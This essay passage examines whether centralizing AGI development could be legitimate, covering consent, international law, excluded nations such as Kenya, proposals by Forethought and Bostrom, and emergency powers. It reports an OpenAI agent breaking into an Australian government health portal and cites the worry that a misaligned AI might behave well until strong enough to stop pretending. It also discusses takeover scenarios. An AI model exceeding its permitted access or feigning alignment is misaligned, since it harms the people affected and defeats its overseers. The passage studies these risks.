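Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons permanently took decisions about war away from citizens. She says a conventional war needs their consent twice, because Congress has to declare war and then large numbers of people have to agree to fight. Nuclear weapons let a few people kill millions without either form of consent. She cites Richard Nixon's remark that he could pick up a telephone and, 25 minutes later, 70 million people would be dead. She thinks this power violates both the constitutional clause that lets Congress declare war and the Second Amendment, which she reads as spreading military power, and so a say over war, across the whole population.

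Her reading of the amendment is hard to reconcile with a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that it protects an individual's right to own a gun for self-defence. Presidents have fought long conventional wars without a declaration of war, beginning in Korea, so nuclear weapons can't be the only reason Congress lost control over going to war. Supporters of deterrence would add that a president may have only minutes to answer a missile attack. That supports letting a president strike back quickly, but not strike first.

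The law professor John Yoo has argued, though not in reply to Scarry, that the Constitution expects Congress to restrain presidents at war mainly by refusing them money. Congress has funded nuclear weapons since 1946 and could stop, so his argument is a serious answer to the claim that citizens have had no say since then. It is a much weaker defence of the wartime project, because the project's officials set out to prevent Congress from using its power over money.

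Her point about soldiers matters most for AI. A president could launch a missile with very few people's agreement, but could govern that way only if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund the programme and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI to have the highest priority for defence supplies. The programme would be more open than the original Manhattan Project because Congress would create it by law. It could also leave several companies in competition. Its purpose differs from that of central control for safety, whose supporters want to end the race.

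Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects a developer that reaches AGI to use it internally at first, to speed up its own research, while the public and most of the government don't know how capable it is. Only a few hurried experts could then check whether the system was safe, and outsiders who might have spotted a mistake would never see the evidence. A few people would also command an enormous workforce of AI systems, with nobody overseeing how they used it.

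An error at the uranium plant in Tennessee supports his first point. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, the army had told managers there very little about how a bomb worked, and assumed they would never have enough purified uranium in one place to be dangerous. A visitor from Los Alamos saw workers handling uranium in water, which makes a chain reaction possible with much less uranium. The plant became safe only after Feynman explained the physics to the people running it, despite the usual secrecy rules. Szilard also claimed that dividing up information had delayed the bomb by 18 months. Groves thought the same policy made people work better, and Franck conceded after the war that the army had been right to insist on it, though at a "stiff price".

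The Manhattan Project hid its work from the public far more successfully than from the Soviet Union. American agents knew by February 1943 that Soviet spies were getting information from the Berkeley laboratory, more than two years before Truman's first full briefing on the project. When Truman told Stalin about a powerful new weapon in July 1945, Stalin already knew about it. Secrecy is usually defended on the grounds that openness helps rivals. Kokotajlo used to find this persuasive, but he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway and to learn a good deal through spying.

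A project should still keep some things secret. Its model weights would be worth stealing, and spies at Los Alamos probably sped up the Soviet bomb. But the public could know that a project exists, what its systems can do, what goals its developers are trying to give them and how strong the evidence of safety is, without getting the weights or the training methods. A farmer would need roughly this information to decide whether to support the project, and members of Congress needed it in 1944.

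In other respects the bomb is a poor guide to AI. The government started the Manhattan Project, whereas private companies already build the most capable AI and sell it to millions of people. A secret start is less likely because the public knows the technology exists, but a government that wanted sole control would have to take the technology from its owners. It would also lack the wartime powers Roosevelt had, since competition with China is not a declared war. Truman lost the steel seizure case even while American soldiers were fighting in Korea.

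The uses of the bomb and AGI differ even more. Until the bomb exploded, its builders wanted it for one purpose, and a wartime Congress could sensibly approve it as a weapon. AGI could also replace most office workers, run hospitals and do the work of the civil service, so a vote for a military programme would not settle whether to use it in those ways. The bomb also couldn't govern anyone, so in 1946 the army still depended on tens of thousands of workers and on money from Congress. That is why a law was enough to move the project into civilian hands.

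## What claims do nations left outside the project have?

If Congress passed a law creating a central project, Americans who opposed it would at least have had a vote for or against the people who passed it, but a farmer in Kenya would not. She would gain as much as an American from a lower chance of AI takeover, but she might face a larger rise in the chance of living under someone else's rule, as the outsiders did in the example of two groups. Her country has some legal protection because states have made promises to each other about force and independence. She also has moral claims that don't depend on what her government has signed.

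### What international law protects

Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organization on the "sovereign equality" of its members, so Kenya and the United States are legally equal. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. A state may still defend itself against an armed attack, and the Security Council may authorize force to keep the peace.

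Under article 1 of both 1966 human rights covenants, peoples also have a right to self-determination, meaning that they may freely determine their political status. The United States has ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights, but both countries have accepted the shared article.

None of this stops a country from building AGI at home. When Nicaragua sued the United States, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state may arm itself as heavily as it likes unless it has accepted a rule limiting it. But central control also means stopping other projects, some of which will be abroad. A missile strike on a foreign data centre would break article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and a cyberattack that wrecked one probably would too. Refusing to sell a country advanced chips would not break it. In 1945 the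 other delegates rejected Brazil's proposal that the Charter forbid economic coercion as well as force.

The Security Council offers a lawful route to central control. It could declare uncontrolled AGI development a threat to the peace and then order every country to stop, and its decisions bind all UN members. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order, so neither the United States nor China could use the Council against the other. But if all five agreed, they could use it against everyone else.

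Self-determination matters most if the project ends up in charge. A people that has to obey a foreign AGI project is not determining its own political status, even if the project took control without force. But no court could make a dominant project comply. The United States lost the Nicaragua case in 1986, refused to accept the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and it was far less dominant then than the owner of a superintelligence would be.

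Sovereign equality also protects governments better than it protects people. A dictator can sign a treaty on behalf of subjects who never chose him, and his signature is as legally valid as any other. Signatures alone would therefore not show that the people of the world had agreed.

### Affected, coerced or dominated

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended it in 2007 to answer the question of who should have a vote in a democracy. A vote can't settle that question, because people would first have to know who may take part. Goodin thought living in the same country mattered only because neighbours' interests usually depend on one another. He concluded that the principle, applied strictly, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

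Many philosophers reject the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, because it could give Kenyans a vote on a bridge in Ohio. This objection is much weaker for AGI, which might kill or govern Kenyans. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have suggested giving people power in proportion to their stakes, which would leave the bridge to Ohio and still give Kenyans a substantial say over AGI.

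If Goodin is right, an American law is not enough to authorize a central project that could affect everyone. But his principle also counts against the competing companies. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that an agent built by OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal for health data. Australians had no more say in the agent's development than Kenyans did.

Other philosophers think that only the people a government coerces are entitled to a say. When the Federal Reserve raises American interest rates, borrowers in Kenya may pay more, but the Fed isn't coercing them. On this view, foreign companies that the project shuts down have a claim from the first day. A Kenyan farmer has a claim only if the project begins to rule her, and by then she may have no way to press it. Someone who holds this view should therefore want her to have a say in any decision that could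 create a power able to coerce her.

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why people in a nation left outside the project can complain before anyone gives them orders. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. A project that could disarm Kenya whenever it liked would dominate Kenya in this sense, even if it sent free medicine every year. To avoid this, either the project must lack that power or the people subject to it must be able to control how it is used.

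One objection is that small countries already live with this. The United States could destroy Kenya with nuclear weapons. But it couldn't easily govern Kenya, because that would take many soldiers and a lot of money, and other powers might resist. AI systems that did the soldiers' work would remove much of that protection. Another objection, which Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have made to Pettit, is that people lose freedom only to the extent that interference is likely. If they are right, the farmer's complaint depends on how likely interference is. In the two-group example, her chance of living under lasting autocracy rose by ten percentage points, so she has a serious complaint on their view too.

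### How a project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could come to rule outsiders without anybody planning it. If the project can make its systems do what it wants, it has to decide whose wishes they follow. The obvious choice is its own governing board, which could settle anything the systems' written principles left unclear and change the principles. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence quickly, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate the world.

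Forethought thinks such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, rapidly build an army, "bloodlessly disarm all other military powers" and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. It becomes more likely the faster AI improves, the longer rapid improvement lasts and the less the project depends on outside suppliers. The project could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice.

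A company is less likely than a national project or a coalition to end up governing the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A national project has no government above it. Other countries might restrain it by threatening war, or by refusing to supply parts for making chips until it shared its model weights. A coalition would be harder to restrain, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain.

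Even so, Forethought prefers a coalition, because several governments could check each other. A company's chief executive could outwit the board and become a dictator, and a single government could turn authoritarian. The footnotes to the forum version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, include a simple model of this. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and four would have to cooperate, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

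The model assumes that the four leaders turn authoritarian independently, but a war or a movement that crosses borders could affect them all. If there were a 5% chance of such an event and it turned all four, the danger would be at least 5%, about 30 times the model's figure. The model also covers only autocracy within the coalition. Britain was a democracy in the 1930s and still ruled hundreds of millions of Indians who had no vote for Parliament. A coalition could likewise rule outsiders who had no vote, even if all its members kept holding elections.

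### Why only democracies?

Forethought gives three reasons for favouring a coalition of democracies over a project that the whole world governs democratically. The United States would have to give up a great deal of power to join a global project, so pushing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. Including everyone would also add little moral diversity, and it might make authoritarian rule more likely.

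The point about American willingness is the strongest. Outsiders who would prefer a coalition to a purely American project have a reason not to insist on something better that would never happen. But a reason to tolerate the coalition doesn't give it a right to rule them. The argument also depends on the United States being strong enough to refuse anything better, and that strength is much of what worries outsiders.

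The argument about diversity relies on orders of magnitude. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This may be a fair way to measure variety of opinion, because many people hold similar views, but it is a bad way to measure how many people have been wronged. A country that let only a tenth of its citizens vote would also lose just one factor of ten, and nobody would consider that a minor fault.

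Forethought adds that neither arrangement would represent most beings who matter morally, because they will live in the future or are animals or digital minds. Even if that is true, it doesn't excuse failing to consult people alive today in excluded countries such as Kenya.

The argument about authoritarianism relies on a survey of 24 countries. According to Forethought, 64% of people there said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Those countries are the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

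The survey appears to be the one in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports a median of 31% across the 24 countries, with India highest at 85% and Sweden lowest at 8%. The median counts every country equally. Forethought doesn't explain its much higher figure of 64%, but weighting countries by population could produce something like it, since India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries.

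Even if both figures are right, they don't show that including more people would lead to autocracy. Respondents were judging how to run their own country, and an Indian who admires strong leaders may not want to obey an American one. Many may also not have meant their answers as proposals. When Pew Research Center asked in an open question how to improve democracy, no more than 1% in any country surveyed suggested replacing it with another system.

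The same reasoning could also take votes away from people inside the coalition. In Britain, 47% of people with below-median incomes supported an authoritarian system, compared with 27% of those with higher incomes, but that doesn't justify giving poorer Britons less say in their government. And if low support for strongmen were the test of membership, Sweden would qualify before the United States, yet Sweden isn't on the list. The countries on it were included because they lead in AI, are close allies of the United States or supply the chip industry. Forethought offers the list as a prediction, and outsiders may see it as a group of countries chosen for their usefulness.

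Forethought describes the paper as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue, and says it holds the recommendations weakly. The recommendations cover only what becomes more desirable if a world government is a real possibility, and other considerations might outweigh them. In a companion paper, Forethought says that most of the gains come from a monopoly on AGI that also keeps the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A project could hold that monopoly and prevent dictatorship in the leading country, yet still dominate everyone outside it.

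### Can benefits replace a vote?

Under Forethought's plan, countries outside the project would receive major benefits from AGI and credible reassurances that the project would respect their sovereignty. This is partly to protect the project, since countries that expect a world government might steal model weights, skimp on safety or attack the project. Forethought would still be reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

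Benefits could be worth more to the Kenyan farmer than a vote. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's population, so its vote in a perfectly representative world body would rarely decide anything, while a cure for malaria would make an immediate difference to her. Kenya's government might sensibly trade its vote for benefits like that.

If Kenya agreed to that trade, it would be accepting the benefits in return for its consent. If the coalition decided for Kenya that the benefits were enough, it would be setting the terms alone, like Nozick's stranger who breaks your arm and pays you for it. Kenya can negotiate terms only while it can still refuse. It might ask for medicine, a vote, or a promise that the project would never operate on its territory.

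Reassurances are harder to provide than medicine. A board that could disarm every other country could also ignore its promises to them, and the next board might want to. In 1994, as Ukraine was giving up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and Russia gave it written assurances that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. An assurance is more credible when the country receiving it can still retaliate.

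### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the nearest precedent for countries accepting unequal status in exchange for benefits. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. The others promised never to acquire any, and in return would get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Under article VI, all members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

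About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is good evidence that countries will accept an unequal arrangement if they gain from it. Most of them also wanted their neighbours not to have the bomb, just as outsiders might want nobody else to build a dangerous AGI. India refused to join, and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998.

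Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that nuclear-armed countries ignore article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that the article requires states to finish disarmament negotiations, not just hold them. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but every country the treaty allowed to have them still does. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

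The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 its members could have renewed it for another fixed period and made the next renewal depend on disarmament. Instead, they extended it indefinitely and lost that leverage. This gives outsiders negotiating over AGI a reason to seek a fixed term, though it would help them only if the project still needed their agreement when the term ended.

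### The Marshall Islands

In 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, to leave so that the United States could test atomic bombs there, which he said was for the good of mankind. Their leader, Juda, agreed, but he could hardly have refused, because the US Navy had occupied the islands since 1944. In 1947 the United Nations made the United States trustee of the islands, under an agreement that obliged it to protect the inhabitants' health and land.

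The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In 1954, American scientists underestimated the force of one of them, a hydrogen bomb, and its fallout landed on people living on Rongelap Atoll. The Americans took about two days to evacuate them. Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations that spring to stop the tests, but the tests continued for another four years.

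In 1986 the United States set up a $150 million fund for the damage. A tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion, but the fund ran out of money with most of that unpaid.

The Marshallese had a democratic protector, a formal promise and compensation, which is much of what Forethought would offer outsiders. But they could not vote in American elections or stop the nuclear tests. They lived under a trustee, whereas most countries outside an AGI project would at least begin as independent states. If the project gained a decisive advantage, however, those countries might become almost as dependent as the islands were.

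In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries took part in the negotiations, and none has joined. The ban probably adds to the stigma on the weapons, but a large majority of the world's governments couldn't make those nine give them up.

### Buying a share

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments all over the world, including those outside the host country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them. Anyone could buy ordinary shares. Citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI might also buy shares with ten votes each, and a few key parties might hold shares with 1,000 votes each. One country might be allowed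 to own up to 20% of the company.

Bostrom doesn't take sides on whether there should be one company or several. A single company would mean central control, because the host government might refuse to license any others. He thinks the present situation already resembles having several.

He defends his plan partly on grounds of fairness, because an American national project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If Americans had equal shares in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership.

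The eight likely members of Forethought's coalition have about 750 million people, or 9% of the world's population. If influence were equal among those people, the same coefficient would be about 0.91.

| Arrangement | Who has a stake | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American national project | 4.2% of the world's people | 0.96 |
| Coalition of eight democracies | About 9% | 0.91 |
| Open global investment | Anyone with money to invest | 0.90 to 0.92 |

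By Bostrom's own measure, his proposal is about as unequal as a coalition of democracies. He mentions further advantages, such as the taxes that governments around the world would collect from shareholders.

Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have less under an American project or a privately held company, and that their governments or charities could buy shares for them. But 1% of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $10 billion, more than 5% of what Kenya produces in a year, and would leave 99% of the shares with other people.

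Shares also wouldn't protect the farmer if the company's leaders, or the government that hosts it, decided to rule her. A dividend would give her some of the wealth from AGI, but her votes as a shareholder would depend on her money, even though her claim to a say rests on what might happen to her.

Some of Bostrom's safeguards would give outsiders real power. He suggests building some of the data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the project's host government broke its promises. He also describes a switch that would let the centres run only while enough countries kept sending signed messages, so a large enough group of countries could shut the project down but no single country could. Bostrom proposes the switch to deter the United States from taking over the company, but countries could also use it to enforce a promise to respect their sovereignty. It would work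 only as long as the project couldn't remove it or secretly build centres without it.

### What excluded countries are asking for

Governments outside the United States and China have mostly asked for rules and testing, not shares or seats in a monopoly. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every member state can take part. Neither can make binding rules. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

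Before the first dialogue, in July 2026, two networks of civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for an approach to AI led by countries of the Global South and based on human rights, development and environmental limits (*Joint statement*, 2026). The networks don't represent governments. Their goals go far beyond preventing a takeover, so a treaty written only for that purpose might satisfy few of the people they speak for.

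On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also proposes that UN members consider a new institution to set standards and help verify compliance. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

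The leaders of Canada, Germany and Australia, all among Forethought's likely coalition members, signed a non-binding statement supporting oversight through the UN. Because the statement is non-binding, their signatures don't prove that they would turn down a place in an exclusive project, but they do show that the leaders were willing to support a system in which countries outside the project would have a voice.

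The countries pushing hardest for global AI safeguards mostly use systems that others develop, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. The same article reports that President Trump told the UN the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. He repeated his position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

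The United States has been more willing to talk to China alone. In September the two governments agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November the two sides also expected to share methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that at Shenzhen the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI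 technology days before the meeting.

Analysts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to cover serious accidents, such as an AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, and then agree on which ones justify a warning. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. Even a modest channel could benefit everyone by preventing a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers, but the Australians whose health portal an OpenAI agent entered have no part in the channel. If the two governments later moved from exchanging warnings to dividing control of AGI between them, the rest of the world would be in much the same position as under a single project.

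Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China in AI, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of technological independence. Some have leverage. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Japan and South Korea supply materials and memory. Yet Taiwan isn't among Forethought's eight likely members and has no seat at the UN. Kenya has much less to withhold, so it would depend on the countries with leverage to bargain for more than their own places in the project.

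Nations outside the project would have to start negotiating soon, because a project that could make its own chips would no longer need their agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to take effect. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 will say there isn't time.

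## Does an emergency excuse acting without authorization?

If there isn't time to get authorization, the president can change his argument and admit that nobody has authorized him to centralize control of AI, but say that the danger is too close for him to ask first. We accept this argument in small cases, as when a passer-by breaks down a door to rescue a child from a fire without asking the owner. Governments make the same argument, and some philosophers who care a great deal about consent have accepted it.

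### Prerogative and the Roman dictator

Locke is one of those philosophers. In chapter 14 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says that a ruler may act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it", a power he calls prerogative. His example is also a fire. The law protects an innocent man's house, but officials may have to pull it down when the house next door is burning.

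Locke gives rulers this discretion, which he calls prerogative, because legislators can't foresee everything, and he lets it last only until the legislature can conveniently meet and deal with the matter. Congress can meet quickly, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, so prerogative might cover the president for a few days or weeks. It also covers only what the danger requires, so officials who pull down a house to stop a fire can't then keep the land.

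Locke knew that a ruler could abuse prerogative. If the ruler also controlled when the legislature met, nobody on earth could judge between him and his people, and they could only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke meant taking up arms. Armed revolt would be little use against a ruler whose AI systems fought for him.

The Roman Republic gave emergency power to an office with a time limit. When the two consuls who normally governed seemed unable to handle a war or a riot, one of them named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator could command nearly everyone, but only to carry out a particular task, and he had to step down within six months. According to Livy, Cincinnatus left his plough in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. Some of that story may be legend, but Rome appointed dozens of dictators over about three centuries, and they gave the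 power back.

Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses on Livy* that the dictatorship did Rome no harm as long as dictators were appointed through the public procedure, and that the harm came from men who took power for themselves. Sulla became dictator with no time limit after his army had captured Rome, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Their soldiers were more loyal to them than to the Senate, so the Senate could not enforce the old limit on a dictator's term.

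The defender of central control could propose an emergency office modeled on the Roman dictatorship, which would be much better than a seizure of power. But a Roman consul had to name someone else as dictator, while the president would both declare the emergency and take the power. A dictator could also keep to his six-month term partly because he depended on citizens who expected him to leave office.

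### Walzer's supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) made the best-known modern argument about emergencies. He held that a country fighting a just war may deliberately kill civilians if defeat is imminent and would be a catastrophe of an exceptional kind, such as Nazi rule over Europe. He called this a supreme emergency, borrowing the phrase from Churchill. He judged that Britain was justified in bombing German cities at first, when it seemed to have no other way to avoid defeat, but not later, when Germany was clearly losing.

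AI takeover would satisfy the second condition. If killing innocent people can be right in such an emergency, taking over a few companies seems minor by comparison. But Walzer was asking what a leader may do to the enemy. Churchill was already the lawful head of a government that the House of Commons could remove, so his authority did not depend on the theory. A defender of central control has to stretch an exemption from the rules of war into a justification for acquiring power.

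Lasting autocracy may also be a catastrophe of the kind Walzer had in mind. He thought the survival and freedom of political communities were the highest values in international society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes a later essay in which he says a supreme emergency requires a danger of nothing less than "communal death". A people that permanently lost its self-government would have suffered something close to that. So the president would be invoking a supreme emergency to justify an act that makes another one more likely.

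Other governments could claim the same excuse. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether our enemies could also use the idea. If an American president may seize control of AI because Chinese developers might cause a catastrophe, China's leaders may presumably sabotage the American project because they fear foreign rule. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's exemption as tightly limited, but those limits help only if each government applies them honestly to itself.

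The philosopher Brian Orend thinks that leaders who break the rules in a supreme emergency still do wrong, though we may excuse them. He compares them to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against someone trying to murder him. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that governments don't act out of animal terror. Churchill's ministers discussed the bombing of German cities in committees and weighed the alternatives. Leaders whose officials have had time to compare options and draw up plans for an AGI project can't claim to have acted in panic either.

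Orend's excuse would also give the president less than he wants. If we excuse the man with the human shield, we decline to punish him, but we don't oblige the bystander to stand still.

### Thinking beforehand

Elaine Scarry, whose case against nuclear weapons also concerned consent, argues against the emergency excuse in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011). She says governments offer a false choice between thinking and acting, because people can do the thinking before the emergency comes. People can give cardiopulmonary resuscitation within seconds because they have practised steps that others worked out. Scarry also describes Canadian prairie communities that agree in advance how to help each other, Switzerland's shelters for its population, and the constitutional rule that Congress must declare war.

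Heart attacks are common, so doctors can test and improve the procedure for them, but nobody has experience with an AI takeover, and a plan written in 2026 might not fit the actual danger. People can still decide in advance who may order a halt, how long it may last, and who can overrule it, even if they don't know which system will be dangerous. *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that about 90 percent of constitutions have provisions for emergencies, though the people who wrote them could not foresee each flood or coup.

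Scarry's argument is awkward for a president who has heard warnings about AI for years and never asked Congress for such a law. His neglect doesn't make the danger less real, and he should still act to stop it. But he can't use a shortage of time that he helped create to justify keeping the power after the emergency ends.

### The legal test

Human rights law turns these ideas into conditions. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights during a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency, do only what the situation strictly requires, respect its other obligations under international law, avoid discriminating on grounds such as race or religion, and tell the other parties to the covenant which rights it has suspended. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29,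 States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) adds that the measures must be temporary and the state's main aim must be to restore normal rights.

The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which a group of lawyers drew up at a 1984 meeting in Siracusa, Sicily, are not binding, but they are more demanding than the treaty's text. They require countries to set in advance the procedure for proclaiming an emergency, and the legislature to review any emergency promptly and regularly. Courts must stay open, and a government's own judgement that its measures are necessary "cannot be accepted as conclusive".

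Article 4 of the covenant forbids governments to suspend some rights even in an emergency, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought. The right to take part in public affairs and vote in genuine elections, in article 25, is not among them. A defender could point out that the covenant therefore lets a government postpone elections if it has to. But article 27(2) of the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Law Group quotes in a brief to the Inter-American Court, forbids governments to suspend the right to participate in government. The United States signed that convention in 1977 but never ratified it.

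A government might not need article 4 to merge the AI companies, because the covenant doesn't protect property. It would need article 4 to read the messages of people who might be training models in secret, to forbid engineers to speak about the project, or to postpone an election. Still, article 4's conditions are a sensible test for any emergency power, including powers the covenant doesn't mention.

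### Is the danger near enough?

The Siracusa Principles allow measures only against "an actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", not because of "an apprehension of potential danger". That standard is hard to meet because forecasts of powerful AI vary so widely. Amodei has said that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Researchers surveyed by Grace and her colleagues in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Forecasts made in 2026 still range from a couple of years to several decades.

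The defender can answer that imminence is the wrong requirement for AI. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, repeat AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that there may be no "fire alarm" for dangerous AI. A system with the wrong goals might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. If so, the danger would not become clear until it was too late to act. Walzer himself dropped strict imminence when he discussed striking first. *Just and Unjust Wars* requires a "sufficient threat", meaning that the other side clearly intends harm and is actively preparing it, and that waiting would greatly increase the risk. AI developers are certainly preparing something, and waiting may be dangerous, but they don't intend to hurt anyone.

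Imminence matters because it affects how much people lose by waiting for a decision. In the worked example, central control lowers the expected loss by 0.025. Suppose Congress needs three months to debate central control, and that it is useless if a dangerous system arrives before the vote.

| When the system might arrive | Chance that it arrives during the debate | Expected loss from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
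| Any time in the next six months | 50% | 0.0125 |
| Any time in the next two years | 12.5% | 0.0031 |
| Any time in the next ten years | 2.5% | 0.0006 |

If the system could arrive at any time in the next ten years, holding the debate loses a fortieth of the advantage, and the claim that "there isn't time" is false. If it will arrive within six months, waiting loses half. That is a serious loss, but the president could avoid most of it by ordering a halt to training while Congress debates. The halt would not stop developers abroad, and a public debate might tempt them to speed up. The plea of emergency is therefore strongest when the system is expected soon and developers abroad could build it.

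### Are milder measures available?

A measure isn't strictly necessary under the Siracusa Principles if ordinary measures would deal with the threat. In the earlier example, licensing achieved 90% of central control's advantage, though nobody knows whether it would work that well in practice. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the government can restrict a model at short notice without owning the company.

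In a 2006 preface, Walzer argues that the embargo, inspections and no-fly zones imposed on Iraq after 1991 had stopped Saddam Hussein from developing weapons, so the 2003 invasion was unnecessary. He thinks governments need a theory of force short of war that is more permissive than the theory of war. Tracking chips and inspecting data centres would be the equivalent measures for AI. Containment of Iraq broke down partly because the United States did almost all the work and could abandon it alone, which suggests that several countries should share the work of any AI scheme.

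A supporter of the invasion could have argued that containment was expensive and wouldn't last, so a short war would do less harm. Walzer answers that this argument depends on an optimistic estimate of the war's harm, and that we aren't morally allowed such optimism about risks we impose on other people. A president who assumed that a monopoly carried only a 5% risk of autocracy would need a good reason for not assuming a higher one.

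### Could the power be ended?

A state has to end emergency measures as soon as it can and then restore all rights in full. Floods and wars end, but the emergency used to justify central control of AI has no obvious end, because somebody could build a dangerous model as long as people have chips and know how to train one. The reason for the monopoly would be just as good in its thirtieth year as in its first. International IDEA's *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021) lists "permanent" emergencies among the risks that emergency laws pose to democracy, and AI could produce one even if those in control acted in good faith.

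The project might announce that the emergency was over once its own superintelligence could protect everyone. By then it could refuse any order to disband, and neither an expiry date in the law nor two-year funding would stop it. So the emergency power would have to end before the project reached superintelligence, which is when its supporters most want it.

### Who declares the emergency?

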